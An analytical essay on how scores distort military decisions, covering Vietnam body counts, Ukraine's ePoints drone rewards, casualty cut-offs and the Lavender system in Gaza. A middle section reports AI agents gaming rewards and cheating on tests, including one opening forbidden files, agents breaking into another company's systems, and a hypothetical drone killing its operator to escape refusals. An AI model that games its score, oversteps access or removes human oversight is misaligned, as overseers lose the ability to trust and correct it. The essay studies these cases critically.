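### Body counts and hamlet grades in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam fought without a front line, so they could not show progress by the territory they gained. General William Westmoreland, who commanded them until 1968, pursued attrition and looked for a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. The number of enemy dead became a leading measure of how the war was going and how well each unit was performing.

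The body count in Vietnam was the number of dead a unit reported after a fight. It was a poor guide to whether the dead had been fighters or civilians, and a weak guide to the crossover point, when the enemy would be losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. In 1967 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, under Alain Enthoven, argued that the enemy started most of the firefights and could limit its losses by starting fewer. American units could therefore try harder to raise the body count without bringing the crossover point any closer.

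Commanders compared units by their body counts, and an officer's career could depend on them. Some units guessed, counted the same bodies twice or listed dead civilians as guerrillas. The pressure also affected how units fought. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only about 750 weapons. Fighters sometimes carried away the weapons of their dead, so the ratio alone is weak evidence that many of the dead were civilians. The army's inspector general later estimated that the operation may have caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties.

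Many senior officers distrusted the body count. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. Only about 2% considered the body count a valid measure of progress, and about six in ten said units often inflated it.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, begun in 1967, was meant to measure who controlled the countryside, which was closer to the mission aim. Each month American district advisers graded some 12,000 hamlets from A to E, or V if the Viet Cong controlled them. They used 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, such as schools, health and local government. Computers used the grades to calculate the percentage of the population living in relative security.

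An adviser could not visit every hamlet each month and relied heavily on South Vietnamese officials, who had reasons to report good news. A falling grade could also look like the adviser's own failure. At the end of 1967, a few weeks before the Tet Offensive, the system placed about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas. The attackers concentrated on towns and cities, which the hamlet grades did not cover, so Tet is weaker evidence against the grades than it first appears.

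The Americans later had advisers answer factual multiple-choice questions, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade. The data also kept some value, since the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them decades later to study violence in the war. The system's worst problems came from asking people to grade results for which their superiors held them responsible.

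### Points for Ukraine's drone crews

Ukraine has linked the supply of weapons to a score. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* says the Army of Drones Bonus, usually called ePoints, began in late 2024. A unit uploads video of a successful strike, analysts in Kyiv check the footage, and the unit receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. The scheme rewards human crews, who select the targets and carry out the strikes, so it is evidence about how people respond to a score. Nothing suggests that any autonomous weapon maximises ePoints.

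The government keeps the current values secret, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The values in the table come from officials and press reports at different dates. Most are from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, but the value for a drone operator is from DroneXL (2025) and the value for a wounded soldier is from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*.

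| Result | Points | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | mid-2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | mid-2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | mid-2025 |
| Soldier killed | 2, then 6, later 12 | 2025 |
| Soldier captured | 10 times a kill | mid-2025 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | November 2025 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | May 2026 |

The increases in points for killing infantry changed the trade-off between targets considerably. At first, destroying a tank earned 40 points, as much as killing 20 soldiers. If the tank still earned 40, it was worth about seven soldiers when the value of a soldier rose to 6, and just over three when it rose to 12. The points also buy weapons such as the Vampire, a heavy drone that can carry a 15-kilogram warhead. It cost 43 points in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of *Politico*'s reporting. Killing eight soldiers earned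 enough for one drone at 6 points each, and killing four would be enough at 12 if the price had not changed.

Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. If that multiplier still applied when a kill earned 12 points, a capture would have earned 120, three times as many as destroying a tank. A score can therefore reward a crew for holding its fire, but other differences in points reward further attacks. A damaged tank earned half as much as a destroyed one, which gave a crew a reason to hit it again whether or not it could still fight. If a crew can also collect the four-point difference between a wounded soldier and a dead one, the schedule rewards a second strike on someone the law may already protect.

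### Points, drones and the Russian death toll

Mykhailo Fedorov ran the scheme as digital minister and was then defence minister until July 2026. He told Politico that raising the points for infantry from 2 to 6 "doubled the number of destroyed enemies in one month", a remark Euromaidan Press repeats. After the second increase, to 12, Ukrainian officials said teams competing for points had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) published that figure, and The Independent, citing The Guardian, described it as double that of the previous October. These reports, and DroneXL's, rest on the same official claims, so they do not confirm one another.

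Crews probably responded to the points, but several other things changed at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the increase came from the points.

One was the number of crews. According to The Guardian, 400 drone units were taking part by early November, up from 95 in August. If the 18,000 covers only the units in the competition, the total would have risen as more joined, even if no crew had changed its behaviour. (Participation figures are themselves hard to reconcile. In mid-2025 Fedorov told the BBC that 90–95% of fighting units were already taking part.)

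The supply of drones was growing too. Ukraine was making more than 5 million small attack drones a year by 2025. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that by August 2026, units had ordered $1 billion of equipment through the market in its first year and received around 500,000 drones, ground robots and other systems. Some of this is due to the scheme, which moves drones to the crews that hit the most targets, and those crews then earn more points. The Independent quotes a description of this as "a self-reinforcing cycle". A crew that kills twice as many soldiers after receiving twice as many drones may not have changed its choice of targets.

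Russian tactics also changed, which complicates the claim most. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told The Washington Post that officials raised the points for infantry because Russia was pulling its equipment back and sending small groups of infantry forward. That shift would have given crews more soldiers and fewer tanks to attack, so the number of soldiers killed would have risen even if the points had stayed the same.

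The later figures fit this explanation. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026), Fedorov reported that more than 35,300 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026 and said the higher points had "paid off". That is nearly twice the September figure, yet killing an infantryman earned 12 points both in the autumn and the following May. Some crews may have been slow to respond, and the two totals may not cover the same forces, but an unchanged reward is a weak explanation for the increase. The Washington Post also mentions Russia's heavy losses in massed assaults and the lack of foliage to hide troops in autumn and winter.

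A better test would take crews with similar numbers of drones and similar targets within reach, and compare the mix of targets they attacked before and after a change in points. Ukraine probably has the data, because analysts log every verified hit, but the public claims are based on totals.

### Distortion or steering

Some soldiers told the BBC that the scheme made up for lost equipment and helped tired crews keep going. A soldier called Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, and that some would deliberately attack a vehicle that was already disabled. Such a strike uses a munition and does little or nothing for the mission. One soldier's testimony is not enough to establish how common these strikes are, but the gap between 20 and 40 points would lead one to expect them.

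In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two US Army lawyers, Majors Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue that compulsory video could help Ukraine check whether crews obey the law, and that the scheme presumably awards points only for lawful strikes. They also recognise that a crew might leave out questionable footage, or strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They argue that Ukraine's shortage of munitions discouraged hasty strikes because crews could not waste any. That argument was more convincing in June 2025 than it is now, after deliveries on the scale that Laichter reports. A shortage of drones also gives crews a stronger reason to chase the points that buy them.

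The scheme's supporters point out that the values keep changing. Under the revisions of 2026:

- crews that find innovative ways to use unmanned systems receive extra points, a change that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Updated e-Points system*, announced in March together with points for snipers and mobile air defence groups;
- a Russian drone pilot earns twice as much as an infantryman, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* (2026), though DroneXL had reported a similar ratio five months earlier;
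- short-range air defence units earn five times as much for a jet-powered attack drone as for the slower piston-engined kind, a change that Laichter reported on 4 December.

The ministry also planned a coefficient that depends on the strike's distance, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. In the example of the trucks and relay stations, a coefficient of 2.5 for distant targets would raise a relay station from 20 points to 50, and a maximiser would switch from trucks to relay stations. The fivefold reward for jet drones could work in the same way, since it would make an attempt worthwhile even if a crew had a quarter of the usual chance of bringing one down.

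Some people close to the war think this has worked. Sinead Baker interviewed two of them for a Business Insider article, which Low (2026) reposted in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Baker that crews used to concentrate on what was in front of them and now had a reason to pursue barracks, infrastructure and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, was sure that crews were choosing different targets than before, and said the points favour those that Ukraine's general staff has identified as strategically useful. Neither gives figures, and new longer-range drones would have made distant strikes more common anyway.

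In both readings, crews follow the points, but the readings differ on whether the points reflect military value, which depends on the strategy behind them. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because losses would then exceed reinforcements. This is close to Westmoreland's crossover point. But according to the text on the Ukrainian president's website, Zelensky also warned that Russian losses "cannot be the first and the last key objective" and called for strikes on logistics and drone operators.

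Analysts who spoke to The Washington Post disagreed about how much attrition could achieve. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought Russia could not build up reserves while losing soldiers at that rate, but that killing infantry would not be enough to win. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security expected Russia would not run out of men.

Ukraine has one clear advantage over the American command in Vietnam: it revises the score often and in view of the crews. But until somebody notices that the values are wrong and corrects them, a successful crew receives more drones for doing the wrong thing. In June 2026 the defence ministry also guaranteed units a monthly minimum of drones, because supply between brigades had remained uneven. Fedorov did not blame the points in his announcement, but a minimum protects units whose sectors offer few targets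 that earn them.

### AI agents and flawed scores

Crews know what their commanders want and can be ashamed of hitting a wreck for points, but software that learned from rewards may have no comparable restraint. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working with them. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. The paper's simplest illustration is a household robot that is supposed to tidy up but is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards.

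Such cases show only that this can happen. In 2026 several groups measured how often it does in AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a computer's command line to carry out tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, one of the files that should describe a task is empty, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by inventing an answer. In most settings, every leading model in the study exploited the flaw at least sometimes.

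The study also tested whether training made models more likely to game the score. It compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the score more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which resemble the training, than in other tasks. Telling the models not to exploit a particular flaw, or giving them a way to give up, reduced the behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it.

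CheatBench, the test by Phan and colleagues, covers newer agents and ten kinds of work. Each environment makes clear that the user expects honest work, leaves a clue to a shortcut and defines the act that counts as cheating. An agent might have to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file is cheating. Nine agents had average rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (One of the ten categories measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, so the average is not purely a rate of cheating.)

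In one CheatBench run, an agent had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing the agent's abilities. After seven failed attempts, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them with its next command. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions generally reduced cheating, but not reliably. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less.

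Small changes in a task can greatly affect how often an agent cheats. In a chess environment, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed the instruction from beating the best chess programs to demonstrating ability against other players. An agent's cheating rate in one kind of task is also a poor predictor of its rate in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every business task but in only 2% of board games.

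The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

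The lowest rates are an achievement, and they show that making a model more capable doesn't inevitably lead it to game the score. But Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities.

### The drone that attacked its operator

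In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After further training in which it lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

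The scenario was a thought experiment, although news outlets around the world reported it as a test. Hamilton soon explained that he had misspoken, that the scenario came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, in flight or in simulation.

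Its reasoning is sound within limits. If there are ten missile sites worth one point each and the operator refuses three, the drone can earn seven points with the operator in charge and ten without. Penalising one way of removing the operator leaves the others open. But a maximiser would act on this only if its software could connect the refusals with the lost points and could do something to stop the refusals. A weapon that can only circle, match a radar signal and dive can do neither.

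A real incident in July 2026 partly resembled the story. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues, citing OpenAI, list reward gaming as a contributing factor. These agents attacked computers, and had general tools and considerable freedom in how to use them. The incident makes it harder to dismiss the idea that software will interfere with the people and systems around it to raise a score, but we can't estimate from it how likely a weapon is to do so.

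### From test agents to weapons

The percentages from these experiments do not apply to weapons, because they come from language models doing office tasks, puzzles and programming in environments where researchers had deliberately planted shortcuts. Phan and colleagues warn that even a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted shortcuts. Most autonomous weapons have far fewer possible actions than these models, and many only compare a sensor reading with a target profile. A recognition system trained on labelled pictures may mistake a tractor for a tank, but that is an error of perception and not a result of pursuing a score.

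The effect of training on a reward that differs from the real aim does carry over. Suppose engineers train a drone in a simulator that rewards each hit on a tank and does not distinguish working tanks from wrecks. The drone may learn to prefer wrecks, because they stand still. It could do this without deceiving anyone or understanding the mission, and could do it reliably in every test that used the same score. Even if training did not continue in the field, the preference would already be part of the software when the user activated the weapon.

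The experiments on agents are more relevant to planning software, particularly if armed forces build it from language models and let it use tools. Such a system could both propose strikes and help assess their results, which would give it some influence over its own score, as American units had when they reported their own body counts. Ukraine pays reviewers in Kyiv to check the crews' videos for this reason, and the reviewers already have thousands of hits a day to check.

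A score can also become outdated, because the commander's intent may change in a single phone call or email, as Zeskind observes. A human crew that hears peace talks have begun can decide not to attack a truck that is still worth ten points. A machine that maximises points will attack it unless somebody changes the score or switches the machine off.

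## Weighing civilian harm against a small advantage

If a truck worth ten points is parked beside a house, somebody also has to decide whether the expected harm to the people inside would be excessive compared with what the strike would gain. When the gain is small, the rule of proportionality permits very little harm. Armed forces have numerical methods for estimating civilian casualties, and some limit how many a commander may risk without asking a superior. They have no comparable method for estimating military advantage, so a strike can pass every numerical check even if it would achieve almost nothing.

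### One truck, step by step

Suppose a truck full of rockets stops for the night beside a farmhouse. It is due to reload a nearby enemy launcher, which has run out of ammunition, before friendly helicopters cross the valley at dawn. A commander has a drone that could destroy the truck. The numbers in this example are again invented.

The commander starts with the harm that would remain after all practicable precautions. Waiting until the truck is back on the road might avoid the harm, and a smaller warhead might reduce it. If neither is possible, the commander has to estimate who is in the house and what the explosion would do to them. If there are four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home and a 30% chance for each of being killed if they are, the expected number of deaths is 0.6. Injuries and damage to the house count as well, and the rockets on the truck could explode and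 add to the harm.

The military advantage of destroying the truck is that it might save a helicopter and its crew from the launcher at dawn. But the drone could miss, the truck could be carrying something else, or a second truck could arrive in time, and each possibility reduces the expected advantage.

The commander then judges whether the harm is excessive, and no formula gives the answer. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude with the same information. According to the ICRC's commentary on the 1977 treaty, this leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement. Two competent officers could therefore disagree about this strike without either acting unlawfully, though they would be much less likely to disagree if the truck were empty.

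The judgement also has to be revised as circumstances change. At midnight another unit destroys the launcher. The truck looks the same as before, but its rockets are now useless that night unless another launcher is within reach. The family is still at home, so the expected harm is still 0.6 deaths, but most of the advantage has gone. A commander who could defend the strike at eleven o'clock may therefore have to call it off at one.

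The user of an autonomous weapon has to estimate both the civilian harm and the military advantage before activating it. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else will have destroyed the launcher by the time the weapon reaches the truck, the user should count only 40% of the truck's original value. But that figure is an average of two cases. If the launcher survives, the strike will matter a good deal, and if it doesn't, the strike will be close to pointless. A weapon that nobody can recall will strike in either case, while a commander who can wait and check will strike only if the launcher has survived.

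### When the advantage approaches zero

The earlier example of ten munitions had three targets worth 100, 20 and 2. Suppose a strict commander would accept at most one expected civilian death for every 20 units of military value, and a permissive commander one for every 2 units. The law sets no such exchange rate, and an officer who applied one mechanically would be misusing the rule. The figures only illustrate how the acceptable harm changes with the target. The last column gives a preset number of the kind some armed forces have used.

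| Target | Military value | Most deaths accepted, strict | Most deaths accepted, permissive | Fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 100 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Armoured vehicle | 20 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| Truck once the launcher is gone | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 |

The two commanders disagree by a factor of ten. This matters a lot for the launcher but much less for the truck in the last row, because even the permissive commander would accept no more than a 10% chance of killing one person. The relationship between advantage and acceptable harm doesn't have to be linear for this to hold. If a strike with no military advantage can justify no civilian deaths, and the harm a strike can justify shrinks along with its advantage, then any given level of harm becomes excessive once the advantage is small enough. On the ICRC's reading, an advantage must be substantial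 to count, so the acceptable harm would reach zero before the advantage did.

An error about the advantage can therefore be as serious as an error about casualties. Suppose the strict commander believes that a strike is worth 10 and expects it to kill 0.4 civilians. The limit is 0.5, so the strike seems acceptable. If the strike is really worth 2, the limit is 0.1, and the expected harm is four times the limit. The expected harm would also be four times the limit if the strike were worth 10 but the correct casualty estimate were 2, five times the commander's estimate.

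The same overestimate of 8 units would hardly affect a strike on the launcher. If the launcher were worth 92 instead of 100, the strict limit would fall from 5 deaths to 4.6. Mistakes about military value matter most at the bottom of the target list, where officers have the least reason to spend time on each target.

These mistakes are also hard to discover. After a strike, investigators can look for bodies and talk to relatives, so they may learn that the casualty estimate was wrong. To check the estimate of military advantage, they would have to know what the enemy would have done with the truck. Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available beforehand, so an honest mistake about the advantage may not be unlawful. But a commander who never estimated the advantage cannot weigh the harm against it.

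### Collateral damage estimates and casualty cut-offs

The military uses collateral damage estimation to assess the harm side of the judgement. American planners adopted "collateral damage" as a term for civilian harm in the Vietnam era, when the United States was also introducing the metrics described in the previous section. Their early estimates mainly covered infrastructure, and later ones covered deaths. After 2001 the US military added several software programs. One, nicknamed "Bugsplat", used imagery and other data to estimate the harm a strike might cause. A reference table gave the number of people likely to be in different kinds of place.

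Such estimates let planners compare weapons and methods before an attack. They often leave out secondary explosions, which would be a serious omission if the target were a truck full of rockets, and delayed effects such as a hospital losing electricity. They also do not measure military advantage, because the number of people in a building is the same whether the target is a brigade's commander or its cook.

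A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two American examples, both from research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an expected 30 deaths made a strike "high-collateral", which meant it needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Some accounts date the formal introduction of these values to 2011, so the US military seems to have used them before formally adopting them.

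American commanders have also varied the number of civilian deaths they would accept by target. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said in a 2021 interview that the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of an investigation into Israeli targeting, quotes the interview. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018, reportedly because they were ineffective, although few details are public.

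A cut-off has the sensible purpose of making junior officers get approval before doing something with grave consequences, and it gives political leaders some control over the worst cases. Geoffrey Corn, an American specialist in the law of war, stresses that the values were meant to send decisions to more senior people and did not define how much harm was lawful. An officer whose estimate falls below the cut-off still has to judge whether the strike is proportionate.

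But a cut-off does little to stop strikes of small value. With a fixed cut-off of 20, the permissive commander in the table would have to refer a strike on the launcher to a superior if planners expected 30 deaths. A junior officer could still decide on a strike on the truck expected to kill 19 people, though even the permissive commander should accept no more than one death for it. Referral depends only on the casualty estimate, and the cut-off stays at 20 even when the target is worth less. Lower cut-offs for less important kinds of target reduce the problem, and a cut-off of zero solves much of it, since any expected death then requires a second opinion. But a cut-off based on a target's rank or type won't fall when the launcher is destroyed at midnight.

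A limit on civilian deaths can also influence the judgement it was supposed to prompt. People tend to stay close to the first figure they are given, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who can approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians may regard an estimate of 12 as low, although the estimate should be compared with what the strike would achieve.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known reports of a military allowing a fixed number of civilian deaths for each unimportant target concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported the original investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. The investigation relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI tools for finding people to kill.

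Lavender was a decision-support system that proposed people as targets, and officers decided whether to bomb them. According to the officers, it had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. People set the score at which somebody became a potential target and the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, also treats Lavender as an earlier stage of data processing, not as a system that carries out attacks.

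As many as 37,000 Palestinians were on the list at its peak, most of them thought to be junior. The officers said the army began adopting the results wholesale about two weeks into the war, after checking several hundred by hand and finding that 90% were right. One officer told Abraham that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, only to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not members of the military wing.

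Even a perfectly accurate score would have settled only part of the legal judgement. Lavender estimated whether a person belonged to an armed group, which matters for distinction, but not what killing that person would achieve. A driver identified with near certainty could therefore score higher than a battalion commander whose careful phone use made identification less certain.

Without an estimate of military advantage, the reported allowances for civilian deaths are important. According to two of the officers, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. In the past it had not allowed any civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. On several occasions it approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. One source put the expected civilian deaths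 at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

The allowance rose with rank, but not by much. If harm and advantage had to rise in proportion, an allowance of 20 for a junior fighter and 100 for a commander would make five junior fighters together worth as much as one commander. The law doesn't require such a strict relationship, but the officers' descriptions suggest a much wider gap in military value. One was surprised at having to bomb a house to kill a soldier of so little importance, and called such people "garbage targets".

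The officers said that the allowance applied to all suspected junior militants whatever their rank, age or military importance, and that nobody weighed the advantage against the harm case by case. The allowance also changed for reasons unrelated to the individual target. A senior officer identified as B. recalled that after the first week it fell from 15 to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and that the army then raised it again. Another officer, A., gave "lethality" as the reason for the policy.

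Two other reported practices increased the civilian harm from attacks on the least important targets. The army usually struck the men at home at night, where surveillance could find them most easily and where their families usually were too. It also used unguided bombs against junior operatives to save more expensive weapons for more important targets. In the version held by the AI Incident Database, an officer says the army would spare a junior target in a high-rise, because hitting a single floor needed a costly precision bomb, but would destroy a smaller building with everyone inside. Matching the price of the bomb to the value of the target saved money, but the proportionality rule allows less civilian harm when the military advantage is smaller, and this practice used the least discriminating weapons where the advantage was lowest.

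The chance of a mistake reduces the advantage further. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man is a fighter and an 80% chance that he is at home when the bomb lands. The expected advantage is then 72% of what it would be if both were certain, but the ten other people in the house are in just as much danger. If he is at home and isn't a fighter, his death is one more civilian death. The investigation reports that some houses were bombed when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked in real time, and that the software for counting the civilians in each home was inaccurate. The estimates of military advantage and civilian harm could therefore both be wrong in the same strike.

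The pressure for more strikes came from political leaders and officers. In an opinion article, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. B. described similar pressure lower in the ranks, where officers shouted for more targets and, on days when they ran short, attacked people with lower scores. These sometimes included police officers and civil defence workers, and B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had dropped.

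### What the Israeli military denies

Israel's military, the IDF, rejected most of this in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is a militant, and that the system is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts must verify each target independently, and that its procedures require it to assess the advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

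*NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in autumn 2026. The title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Soldiers used it as a unit, so "twenty NAZA" meant approval for up to 20 civilian deaths in killing one target. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that the film interviews 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff and includes a claim that the army approved 500 deaths for a single high-value target. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the military replied that it had never planned or approved a strike expected to kill anywhere near that many people. It also denied having automatic allowances of 20 deaths for junior targets or 200 for a senior commander, and said most of the interviewees knew only the early, intelligence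 stages of a longer process.

Some of these objections have merit. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the claim about 500 deaths comes from one interviewee without supporting evidence, and that the filmmakers did not give the military a chance to respond before release. The six officers in the 2024 investigation also differ on important details. One gave the allowance as 15 and another as 20. One said the permissive policy lasted for most of their service, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

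The military's statements mainly describe what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff routinely skipped the required checks. The officers had first-hand experience, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves. The New York Times also reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters, which supports the officers' general account, though not every number. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Records of what military advantage, if any, officers wrote down for each junior target would settle the matter.

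### Whether numbers displace judgement

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that the problem starts well before anyone sets an allowance of 20. She writes that armed forces have long been turning legal and ethical judgements into numbers, and that decision-support systems speed this up. A proportionality judgement depends on the particular situation, but casualty estimates, risk matrices and cut-off values replace parts of it with quantities a computer can process. Considerations that are hard to count then get less attention. Commanders who receive many recommendations quickly may stop questioning them, and may approve a strike that seems justified by the software's output but is not justified in law.

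Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll, two scholars of international law, describe the thinking behind this as cost-benefit optimisation, which seeks to minimise civilian harm and maximise military advantage. They argue that earlier military technologies left the legal reasoning to people, whereas decision support becomes part of that reasoning.

The formula for assigning munitions shows what such an optimiser might look like. A designer could subtract civilian harm from the value of each strike:

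expected military value − w × expected civilian deaths

Here w is the number of units of military value that one civilian death cancels out. For the strict commander w is 20, and for the permissive one it is 2. This would improve on a formula with no term for civilians, because the machine would usually not attack the truck beside an occupied house. But somebody has to choose w, and that choice settles most of what the law leaves to judgement. A machine that maximises the result would also carry out any strike that scored even slightly above zero. The proportionality rule forbids some attacks but does not require a commander to make the rest, and it does not replace the duty to reduce avoidable harm.

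There is a good case for using software to estimate civilian harm, because unaided human judgement is not very consistent. Two tired officers may give different casualty estimates for the same building, and a grieving officer may take less care. B. defended Lavender on these grounds, saying that after 7 October they trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Much of the harm estimate also depends on questions of fact, such as how many people live in a building, how far fragments travel and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Software can apply the same method to these questions every time, and staff can compare its forecasts with what happened and correct them.

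Speed can also help civilians. The commander in an earlier example had seconds to reconsider when an enemy leader picked up a hitchhiker. Software that counts the people near a target again just before impact could give such a commander a better estimate than anyone could make unaided. Dorsey accepts that AI tools can help protect civilians, and cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who think the tools can provide useful input on identifying targets, choosing weapons and estimating damage. But Zhou and Greipl insist that the systems should not replace human judgement in decisions that the law requires.

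The argument for consistency is much stronger for the casualty estimate than for the final decision. If the reports from Gaza are right, the allowance for junior operatives was wrong because it was the same for every one of them. A consistent method helps only if it takes account of the factors that should change the answer, including the military advantage of a strike. Software could record the commander's estimate of that advantage and prompt for a new one when the situation changes, but it could not easily work out the advantage from images of the target alone.

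Dorsey's worry applies even when the casualty figures are accurate, because precise figures for the harm may be set beside a vague description of the advantage, such as "degrades enemy capability". Officers can argue about whether an estimate of 12 deaths should have been 14, but they are less likely to notice that nobody has asked what the capability was for. The remedy is to examine the advantage more carefully while keeping a good casualty estimate.

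### Language models choosing targets

Language models may soon propose strikes to military planners. Drinkall lists several American programmes, including Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operations plans, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for military planning. Drinkall's experiment tested how three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1) chose targets in a simulated war.

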